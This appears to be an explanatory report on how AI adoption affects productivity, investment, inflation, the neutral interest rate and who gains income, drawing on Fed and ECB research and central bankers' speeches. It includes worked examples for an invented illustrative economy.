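The source of productivity growth matters for inflation. Capital deepening requires firms to buy equipment, which adds to demand before it adds to capacity, while improving total factor productivity does not require such purchases. Under the inflation-first view, one would therefore expect a productivity recovery at this stage to depend on capital deepening.

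Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, looked for AI's influence by comparing industries, using the Chicago Fed's productivity figures for each industry and a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. Productivity grew by about 2.5% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. But industries that produce 36% of output accounted for all of this growth, with the rest contributing nothing on balance.

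In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. This may exaggerate AI's effect, since fast-growing industries may also be quicker to try AI. AI use explains less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than that of the information industry, which uses AI much more.

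The St. Louis Fed produced a more favourable estimate by asking workers how much time generative AI saved them. Averaged over all workers, including those who never used it, the saving was about 1.4% of working hours. In a standard model of production, that implies a 1.1% gain in productivity between 2022 and late 2024. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, official productivity growth was 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so AI would account for a little over a quarter of the growth over the two years. This assumes that people spent the time they saved on more work.

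The number is also large compared with some forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade. Either he is too pessimistic or workers overestimate the time they save, and some evidence supports the second possibility. An Atlanta Fed study of companies, summarised by the Canadian bank BMO, found that the gains managers perceived were larger than the gains in their accounts, though sales may take time to catch up.

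Most of the gains in the Atlanta study came from efficiency and innovation, with less from extra equipment, which seems to contradict the San Francisco Fed. But the study measured efficiency by revenue, so a company that uses AI to win customers from a rival looks more efficient even though the economy produces no more than before. A company that rents AI by subscription also needs little equipment of its own, because the equipment is in somebody else's data centre.

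In July, St. Louis Fed economists published a study of what executives say about AI. They used a language model to sort statements from about 490,000 conference calls that 5,198 American companies held with investors between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of the discussion of productivity was about AI. About 95% of the sentences in that portion described gains that executives expected in the future, a share that has hardly changed since 2023.

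Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists, suggested that AI might be producing gains that don't show up in the statistics, because the things it makes abundant also lose value. Suppose a firm paid €100 for one translation last year and pays €100 for two this year. If statisticians miss that the price has halved, they will record no change in price or output, even though output has doubled. An error of this kind, whose size nobody knows, understates productivity growth and overstates inflation by the same amount, so it would support Warsh's case on both counts.

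For Europe, the best evidence comes from a study by Aldasoro and colleagues of more than 12,000 firms, which Panetta cited in February. Successful firms may adopt AI because they can afford it, so the economists predicted each European firm's use of AI from how much similar American firms used it, then compared the European firms by their predicted use. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4%, and that the gain came from an increase in capital per worker.

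Effects are much bigger in experiments on single tasks. In one that Lane cited in March, access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for a writing task by 40%. But someone who spends a tenth of her week writing would save 4% of her week, and her colleagues would still need time to read what she wrote.

### "Wide but shallow" use

At a Fed conference in San Francisco on 16 November, economists told Warsh that firms, more than the technology, determine how fast AI spreads. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) summarises AI use as "wide but shallow". Rubinton and Patro's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) reports that 37% of American workers were using generative AI by August 2025.

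The description fits Europe at least as well. Two thirds of the firms in the ECB's survey used AI, but only 7% made significant use of it. Firms used it mainly to improve their processes, and less often to save on staff or support research. Those that used little or no AI cited a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatibility with their existing software.

The total productivity gain depends heavily on how deeply firms use AI. If AI raised productivity by 4% at two thirds of firms, and those firms produced two thirds of output, productivity across the economy would rise by about 2.7%. If only the 7% of firms that use AI significantly saw that 4% gain, the rise would be about 0.3%.

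ECB staff ran into the same difficulty when they estimated future gains. They assumed that AI makes the tasks it can help with 40% more productive, and varied how quickly workers adopt it. In the slow case, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, and total factor productivity grows by an extra 0.2 percentage points a year. In the fast case, it grows by an extra 0.3 to 0.4 points. Adoption has been much faster than in the slow case, with 40% of euro-area workers already using AI by 2025, but productivity has not risen to match, presumably because many of them use it only for minor tasks such as writing a few emails.

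Shallow use can also lower measured productivity for a while. Staff who spend months reorganising their work around new software are building something valuable, but statisticians count their hours but not what they build. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the resulting dip and recovery the "productivity J-curve". It gives optimists a reason to be patient, though weak figures could also mean that the technology is disappointing.

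### How much firms are investing

Spending on AI is much easier to find than gains from it. The investment firm Apollo estimated that the largest data centre companies planned to invest about $646 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That equals about 2% of US national income, although the companies spend some of it in other countries.

Estimates of how much AI investment adds to American growth differ widely, mostly because of imports. A chip made in Taiwan counts as US investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import because it was not produced in the US. Axios reported that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025.

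| Estimate | Period | Points added to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel | 2025 | About 1 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics, in Fortune | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 |
| Fed economists | First quarter of 2026, annual rate | 0.73 |

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Fed economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen collected public indicators of the AI boom. Their figure for AI's contribution to growth covers software, data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment, and is about a third of the quarter's 2.1% growth. The contribution would have been higher without imported parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and their components alone took 0.45 points off growth.

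AI investment may also have replaced other investment. In the last quarter of 2025, US spending on computer and communications equipment rose by 61%, while spending on other equipment fell by 17%. Tariffs and high interest rates could explain part of that fall. But if spending on data centres crowded out other investment, the boom has added less to total demand than its size suggests.

Europe invests far less than the United States. Total investment is roughly a fifth of output, so Lane's figures imply that digital investment, of which AI is only a part, was very roughly 2.5% of output in the euro area in 2025 and 5% in the United States. In *Trade and finance in a fragmented world*, Panetta (2026) added that data centres account for only a small share of European investment. He credited the AI boom with most of the strength in world growth in 2025 and more than half of the growth in world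 trade.

In November the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned central banks to prepare for this support to weaken. According to the Ukrainian site Banker.ua, the boom had helped many economies withstand the loss of Middle Eastern oil, but high share prices and dependence on AI spending had created new risks and added to inflation. The support could disappear without a crash, because AI investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the data centre companies spent $646 billion again next year, their contribution to growth would drop to about zero. A cut of a quarter would remove spending worth about 0.5% of US income, some of which would have gone to foreign suppliers.

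### Electricity, chips and petrol

American computer prices rose by nearly 10% in the year to September 2026, after falling for years as chips improved. The increase then accelerated to an annualized 25% over the three months to October, or a little under 6% in those three months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Analysts at TD Securities and Morgan Stanley attribute part of the rise in electronics prices to AI's demand for chips.

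Data centres can raise the price of laptops because both need memory chips. Manufacturers can't quickly build new factories, so they sell to whoever pays most. Micron, one of the three largest producers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers so it could supply bigger customers. Smartphone prices rose more in October than in any other month on record, but Apple launched a new phone that month, so AI is probably not the only reason.

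Electricity prices rose by 0.9% in October, the largest rise since April. In 2025, Bogmans and colleagues at the IMF simulated AI's effect on American electricity up to 2030. The 8.6% price increase that Lane quoted comes from their scenario in which renewable power and transmission lines expand slowly. Consumers' electricity prices rose by more than 6% in 2025, but higher gas prices and the cost of replacing old power lines also contributed. The increase therefore does not show that AI has already caused most of the forecast rise.

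A price affects inflation in proportion to its weight, which is its share of what households spend:

*points added to inflation = weight × price rise*

Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the US consumer price index, so a 10% rise in electricity prices adds about 0.25 percentage points to inflation. The table uses approximate weights.

| | Weight | Price rise | Points added to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
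| Electricity, October 2026 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| Electricity, IMF case to 2030 | 2.5% | 8.6% | 0.2 over the whole period |
| Computers, year to September 2026 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Petrol, year to October 2026 | 3% | 37% | 1.1 |

Petrol added more than 30 times as much to inflation as computers did. Even the IMF's pessimistic case would add only about 0.04 points a year over five years.

These are direct effects on household bills. Shops and factories also use electricity and computers, and may pass on the cost. Without the AI boom, computers would probably have become cheaper. If their price would have fallen by 5%, the boom has raised it by about 15% and added 0.05 percentage points to inflation rather than 0.03. The effect of construction on consumer prices is harder to trace because households don't buy data centres. When a project pushes up electricians' pay, consumers pay more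 for home repairs and, gradually, for rent.

### Which effect is larger

The evidence allows a rough comparison of AI's effects on demand and capacity in the United States. The comparison uses the invented economy's κ of 0.2, meaning that each 1% of excess demand raises inflation by 0.2 percentage points. AI investment adds 0.73% to demand in a year if the pace of early 2026 continues. The St. Louis Fed's figure of 1.1% over two years suggests that AI adds about 0.55% a year to capacity. Based on the previous section's estimate of shareholders' spending, a 10% rise in share prices would add nearly 0.4% to demand.

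| | Output gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | +0.73% | +0.15 points |
| Shareholders' spending | +0.4% | +0.08 points |
| Extra capacity from AI | −0.55% | −0.11 points |
| Dearer computers | none | +0.03 points |
| **Total** | **+0.6%** | **+0.15 points** |

By these estimates, AI is raising American inflation slightly. The estimate of extra capacity is the weakest of the four because it dates from 2024, when fewer people used AI. If AI now adds 1.1% a year to capacity, its total effect on inflation falls to about 0.04 points, too little for a central bank to detect. If AI explained the whole increase in productivity growth since the 2010s, about 1.3 points a year, its effect on inflation would already be negligible or slightly negative.

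The calculated figure could also be too low. Chip factories, power lines and electricians are in short supply, and prices rise faster when buyers compete for things whose supply can't grow quickly. A κ estimated in calmer times would not reflect this. Preston Caldwell, chief US economist at the research firm Morningstar, thinks continued demand from AI could lead the Fed to raise rates several times in 2027.

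Either way, AI explains little of why American inflation is about 2 points above target. Petrol alone accounts for about 1.1 points. In February Panetta put the effect of tariffs at just over half a point, though some tariffs have since come down. The Fed officials who blame data centres for faster price rises are probably right about the direction, but an effect of 0.15 points a year is about a hundredth of a point a month, which would be hard to detect in the monthly figures. US consumer prices rose by 0.87% in March and fell by 0.42% in June (Brown, 2026, *Price pressures persisted in October*).

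### The energy shock in Europe

In January 2026, before the war in the Persian Gulf, euro-area inflation was 1.7%. Competition from Chinese imports was enough to explain this without AI. The volume of imports from China had risen by 27% since the beginning of 2024 and their prices had fallen by 8%, and Panetta reported that price growth was slowing fastest for the goods most exposed to Chinese competition. By June, oil prices had risen, AI had changed little, and ECB staff expected inflation of 3.0% for the year.

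Energy makes up about 9% of what euro-area households buy, so a 10% rise in energy prices directly adds 0.9 points to inflation. If AI had lowered inflation by a tenth of a point, the energy shock would have hidden it. Gas-fired power stations often set the price of electricity in Europe, so when gas becomes more expensive, it is also hard to separate the effect of data centres on electricity bills from the effect of the war.

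The shock also distorts productivity. When sales fall, firms usually keep trained staff they expect to need again, so output per worker drops even though the workers are just as capable. If the strait reopens and sales recover, output per worker will jump, and some people will wrongly credit AI for the increase.

Panetta's comparison of goods suggests a way round the problem. Economists could check whether price growth has slowed more for services that use a lot of AI, such as translation and accounting, than for services that use little. They would have to choose the second group carefully, because some services that use little AI have other reasons for rising prices. Restaurants, for example, use a lot of gas, so in 2026 their prices would have risen faster than accountants' even without AI.

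## What a central bank should do with knowledge of who gains

Panetta wants central banks to study who gains from AI because that would help them forecast inflation. He did not ask them to make the division fairer. In July he compared the present with the Belle Époque, the decades before 1914, when technological progress and prosperity hid growing tensions. He said central banks "are not the main actors" in addressing such tensions, but they must understand how structural change affects the economy.

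### Whether to aim at a fairer division

The EU treaties give some support to the case for the ECB doing more. Besides keeping prices stable, the ECB must support the EU's general economic policies, and the EU's aims include full employment, social progress and less social exclusion. But the ECB has this second duty only where it does not endanger price stability, and "support" implies that somebody else has chosen the policy. If the ECB cut interest rates to raise the labour share, it would be pursuing a goal that no parliament had set.

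Central bankers mostly leave the division of income to governments. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, expects AI to increase inequality among workers even if it helps more of them than it replaces. She looked to countries to build the necessary skills, according to American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*. In a footnote to his July speech, Lane cited research by Antonio Minniti and colleagues that stresses education and taxation. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed until 2014, argued in 2015 that monetary policy is a blunt tool for changing who gets what and that elected governments have better ones.

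A government can tax a shareholder and give the money to a translator who has lost her clients, but a central bank sets one interest rate for everybody. A cut may help the translator find work, but it also raises the value of the shareholder's portfolio.

A central bank also cannot keep helping workers in this way for long. Suppose the ECB kept demand 1% above capacity every year to strengthen workers' bargaining position. With κ at 0.2, inflation would be 2.2% in the first year. If people came to expect each year's inflation to continue into the next, it would be 2.4% in the second year and 4% in the tenth. Schnabel recalled in March that many central banks put growth and employment first in the 1960s and 1970s, and had to tighten policy aggressively after inflation surged. She said in the same speech that the inflation after the pandemic hit people with low incomes and no real assets hardest.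 A central bank that tolerated inflation for the sake of poorer workers could therefore hurt many of them.

A central bank can still use information about who gains from AI in its forecasts, even if it cannot control who gains. The ECB has to follow the oil price although it cannot reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and it needs to know when a government plans to raise value-added tax, which it has no say over.

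A better objection is that the ECB may not need to know who gained, because it can already watch consumption, wages and inflation. In December 2025 Lane himself said that a large and lasting deviation of inflation from target requires a response "regardless of its origin", according to Newsquawk's *ECB's Lane says they have a clear orientation for monetary policy conduct*.

But he also said the right response depends on context, and the cause of a deviation from the inflation target is often the best clue to how long it will last. Suppose inflation falls to 1.8%. If frightened households have cut their spending, the ECB should probably lower its rate. If AI has just reduced firms' costs and demand is matching capacity, the ECB can wait for the effect to fade. Knowing whose income has changed helps the ECB tell these cases apart.

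### Optimal policy with unequal households

Some economists have calculated the best monetary policy in models where households differ in their wages, savings and shareholdings. In one such model, published by Anmol Bhandari, David Evans, Mikhail Golosov and Thomas Sargent in *Inequality, Business Cycles, and Monetary-Fiscal Policy* (2021), households cannot insure themselves against most changes in income, and some own far more shares than others.

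Suppose firms raise their markups, so income moves from wages to profits and inflation rises. If all households were identical, the central bank in this model would raise its rate to limit inflation. With unequal households, the best policy is to cut the rate and accept more inflation, because stronger demand raises wages relative to prices and gives workers back some of what they lost. Bhandari and his co-authors justify this as insurance that households would have wanted to buy before the shock. The best responses to shocks are about ten times as large as with identical households.

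Their result could apply to AI if large firms kept their cost savings as higher markups, which Panetta considered possible. The ECB would then have a reason to cut rates while inflation was rising.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf reach a different conclusion in *Optimal Policy Rules in HANK*. HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian", the name for New Keynesian models with unequal households. They first give the central bank conventional aims, which in simplified form look like this:

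*loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (output gap)²*

The central bank tries to minimize this loss, in which λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Suppose λ is 0.06, κ is 0.2 and a cost shock adds 0.5 points to inflation. The bank then does best to hold output 1% below capacity, which leaves inflation at 2.3%. A deeper slump would reduce inflation further, but the lost output would outweigh the benefit.

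The division of income does not enter this calculation, so the bank should aim for the same inflation and output gap whoever gains, provided that inequality does not change how inflation responds to the gap. Inequality affects only the interest rate needed to reach those targets, because that rate depends on how much households spend. This is very close to Panetta's position.

McKay and Wolf then add reducing inequality to the central bank's goals, and its best policy hardly changes. In their model, a rate cut raises the consumption of different groups by similar percentages. Poorer households gain mainly from more work and higher pay, many in the middle from cheaper mortgages, and the rich from higher asset prices. A policy that helps everybody about equally can do little to change the gaps between them. They find that direct payments to households work much better for reducing inequality.

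Much of the disagreement is about how a rate cut affects profits. In the model by Bhandari and his co-authors, a rate cut raises wages at the expense of shareholders, which makes it a good way to compensate workers. But Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans found in 2005 that US profits rise after a rate cut, which supports McKay and Wolf. Both models also deal with temporary shocks, whereas AI could change the division of income for decades, and a central bank cannot hold wages up for that long.

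### From spending to the interest rate

Even a modest change in spending can require a noticeable change in the interest rate. Suppose a rate cut of one percentage point raises demand in the invented economy by €10 billion, or 1% of output. The shift of €20 billion from workers to owners lowers consumption by between €2.4 billion and €6.8 billion, depending on which measured difference in their spending habits one uses. To offset this, the central bank would have to cut its rate by between 0.24 and 0.68 points, or roughly one to three ordinary quarter-point cuts.

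The same shift would change inflation by only 0.05 to 0.14 points if the central bank did nothing, because inflation responds weakly to demand. The size of the required rate cuts depends heavily on how much a cut is assumed to raise demand. If a one-point cut raised demand by 2%, the required cuts would be half as large. Still, distribution could matter for interest rates even when its effect on inflation is too small to see.

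In other words, the shift lowers the neutral rate by 0.24 to 0.68 points. Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower that rate overall and how much a central bank should rely on estimates of it.

### Temporary and permanent growth

The argument that AI will raise the neutral rate starts from the same textbook relation as before:

*neutral rate = impatience + σ × expected growth of consumption*

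Suppose impatience is 0.5%, σ (people's dislike of having less now than later) is 1, and consumption normally grows by 1% a year. The neutral rate is then 1.5%.

Lane described two ways AI could change this. In one, firms adopt AI slowly, then quickly, until nearly all of them have it. Productivity ends up permanently higher, but its growth returns to normal. In the other, AI also improves research, so productivity keeps growing faster. The table assumes that consumption grows in line with productivity.

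| | Before AI | Early adoption | Rapid adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary rise in growth** | | | | |
| Consumption growth | 1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Neutral rate | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| **Permanent rise in growth** | | | | |
| Consumption growth | 1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Neutral rate | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The neutral rate is the same in both cases until adoption ends, so a central bank setting its rate for the next few months would not need to know which case it was in. Someone lending for 20 years would need to know, because if rapid adoption lasts ten years, the neutral rate over the 20 years from its start averages 1.9% in the first case and 2.3% in the second.

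The size of σ matters more for current policy. During rapid adoption, the neutral rate is higher than before AI by 0.4 points if σ is 0.5, 0.8 points if σ is 1, and 1.6 points if σ is 2. Economists disagree about the value of σ.

Lane also expects AI investment to be volatile, partly because a firm gains more from innovating when other industries are innovating too. The neutral rate could then swing up and down instead of rising smoothly as it does in the table. In October he thought an AI-driven rise in the neutral rate was still far off, according to *Lane*, a German report by Dow Jones (Bentzien, 2026).

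### How inequality and fear lower the rate

The textbook relation treats the population as one household, so it cannot show what happens when income moves from one group to another. Lane defines the neutral rate as the real interest rate at which people want to save as much as others want to invest, which makes the effect easier to see. If owners of capital receive more of the income and save a larger share of it than other people do, desired saving exceeds desired investment until the rate falls enough for firms to invest more or households to spend more.

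Lukasz Rachel's *What Next for r\*?* (2025), which Panetta cited in July, also takes this approach. Rachel treats the neutral rate as the outcome of a market for capital and measures the combined effect of structural forces on it, since their separate effects may not simply add up. If AI raises interest rates, for example, owners with large savings also earn more interest, and they may save much of it.

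Suppose firms in the invented economy want to invest an extra €10 billion in AI. By itself, this raises the neutral rate by 1 percentage point. If income also shifts from workers to owners, who save €2.4 billion to €6.8 billion more of it, the rise shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.8 points. The greater inequality would still hold the neutral rate down after the investment ended.

Precautionary saving can lower the rate further. When future consumption is uncertain, economists subtract a term from the textbook relation:

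*neutral rate = impatience + σ × expected growth − ½ × σ × (σ + 1) × variance*

The variance measures each household's uncertainty about its own consumption growth. Suppose the typical surprise, up or down, is 10%. The variance is 0.1 squared, or 1%, and if σ is 1 the last term lowers the neutral rate by 1 point. If AI makes jobs less secure and the typical surprise grows to 12%, the variance rises to 1.44%. The neutral rate then falls by another 0.44 points, which cancels more than half of the 0.8-point rise from faster growth. A typical surprise of 14% would cancel the whole rise.

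Lane said uncertainty about how regions and income groups will share the gains from AI would hold the rate down. He concluded that AI's net effect on the rate was uncertain.

### Estimates or actual data

That uncertainty supports the advice Nordqvist reported from Panetta's speech, to give estimates of the neutral rate less weight than actual activity, demand and inflation. The estimates in Panetta's own July chart stopped at the end of 2025, and he kept the line flat after that, so they could not reflect the war in the Persian Gulf or the latest news about AI.

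Other central bankers had similar doubts. Action Forex's *Talks in Sintra Highlight the Central Bank Playbook Has Had a Makeover* lists the "diminishing returns" of relying on the neutral rate as one of three main themes of an earlier ECB forum.

The choice affects how a central bank sets its rate. Under a common version of the Taylor rule, when output equals capacity, the policy rate is:

*policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2)*

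If inflation is 2.4%, the policy rate under the rule is 2.6% plus the neutral rate. If estimates of the neutral rate run from 0% to 1%, the recommended policy rate runs from 2.6% to 3.6%, a range too wide to settle most decisions.

Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed a way round this in 2002. The central bank starts from its current rate and adjusts it in response to the data, so it doesn't have to know the neutral rate. A simple version would raise the rate each quarter by half of the excess inflation. With inflation at 2.4%, each increase would be 0.2 points, and the increases would continue until inflation returned to 2%.

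The drawback is that this rule works slowly. If the rate is a full point too low and inflation stays at 2.4%, the rule needs five quarters to correct it. Prices then take time to respond, and Action Forex's *ECB Lane* quotes Lane on the "considerable lags" between a decision and its effect on inflation. In the Chicago Fed's model, when the central bank waited for inflation to appear, inflation stayed above target for about five years. Greenspan, by contrast, did not wait for the official productivity figures in 1996.

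In his July speech, Panetta said AI may help firms adjust prices more often, and digital banking may make savers quicker to move their money to whichever bank pays more. Both would make a rate change work sooner, so acting late would do less harm. But he also said population ageing could weaken the effect of monetary policy.

Acting early on a mistaken forecast also has drawbacks. Lane noted that building and using AI takes a lot of capital, which makes both sensitive to tighter financial conditions. If the ECB raised rates to restrain a spending boom that never came, it could delay the capacity that would eventually lower inflation.

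The best compromise may be the approach Panetta described when he defended the ECB's June rate rise, which the Governing Council judged sensible in a range of scenarios. Small steps suit this approach because a central bank that guesses the wrong path can reverse them without much harm. In the invented economy, a quarter-point increase lowers inflation by only 0.05 points. The approach also lets the bank use early signs of who is gaining, since "actual data" can include a signed pay agreement as well as last year's inflation.

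### Tracking who gains

The ECB already has several sources that could help. Its wage tracker draws on collective pay agreements, many of which fix raises a year or more ahead. Its monthly Consumer Expectations Survey covers households' income, spending and perceived risk of losing their jobs. National accounts show how much of firms' income goes to profits. The Distributional Wealth Accounts estimate how much wealth different groups of households own by combining a detailed survey that runs every few years with quarterly totals for the whole economy.

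| Source | Frequency | Approximate delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tracker | Monthly figures, updated several times a year | Weeks, with some figures for future pay | Jobs lost, hours and individually agreed pay |
| Consumer Expectations Survey | Monthly | About a month | Most of the very rich, and whether people do what they plan |
| Profits in national accounts | Quarterly | Two to four months | Which households receive the profits |
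| Distributional Wealth Accounts | Quarterly | About five months | Income and spending |

If AI began to shift income from workers to owners in January, the survey could show workers' fears by March. Profit figures for the first quarter would arrive in June or July, and the wealth accounts at the end of August. The wealth accounts are therefore more useful as background for interest rate decisions than as a warning.

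The ECB's wage tracker covers agreed pay, so it could also miss the kind of change seen so far in the United States, where employers hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI while base pay in those jobs hardly moved. To detect such a change, the ECB would need to follow hiring by age and occupation as well.

Bank of Italy data suggest that the benefits of AI may go mainly to highly skilled workers and better-organised firms, according to Ethica Societas, an Italian journal. Average pay could then rise even if most workers gained nothing.

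None of these sources isolates the effect of AI or follows one household's wages, dividends and spending together. The second gap is serious because many people receive both wages and income from shares. Tax and bank records, like those behind the Norwegian and French studies of windfalls, come closer. But tax records often arrive a year or more late, and one bank's customers may not resemble the whole population.

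The ECB could start cheaply by asking people in its Consumer Expectations Survey whether they expect AI to raise or lower their income, and whether they have changed their saving because of it. It could then check whether those who expect to lose spend less in the following months. It could also give a random selection of respondents information about AI and jobs, and compare their later spending with that of the others. This experiment would test the part of Panetta's argument for which Europe has the least direct evidence.

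### After the speech

Reuters, Radiocor and Nordqvist reported Panetta's remarks on the day without quoting anyone who disagreed. Over the next six weeks, the ECB published several speeches on related subjects, including *Where AI risks meet* (2026) on 1 October. Another, published on 5 October (ECB, 2026), discussed the difficulty of diagnosing what is happening in the economy, which Panetta had stressed in July. *The AI opportunity for Europe* (2026) and *AI adoption in Europe* (2026) followed that month.

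In November Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB warned that rapid advances in technology pose several risks to financial stability, Central Banking reported in *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026). Judging by the subjects they addressed, ECB officials paid more attention that autumn to how fast AI spreads and what could go wrong in financial markets than to how households would share the gains.
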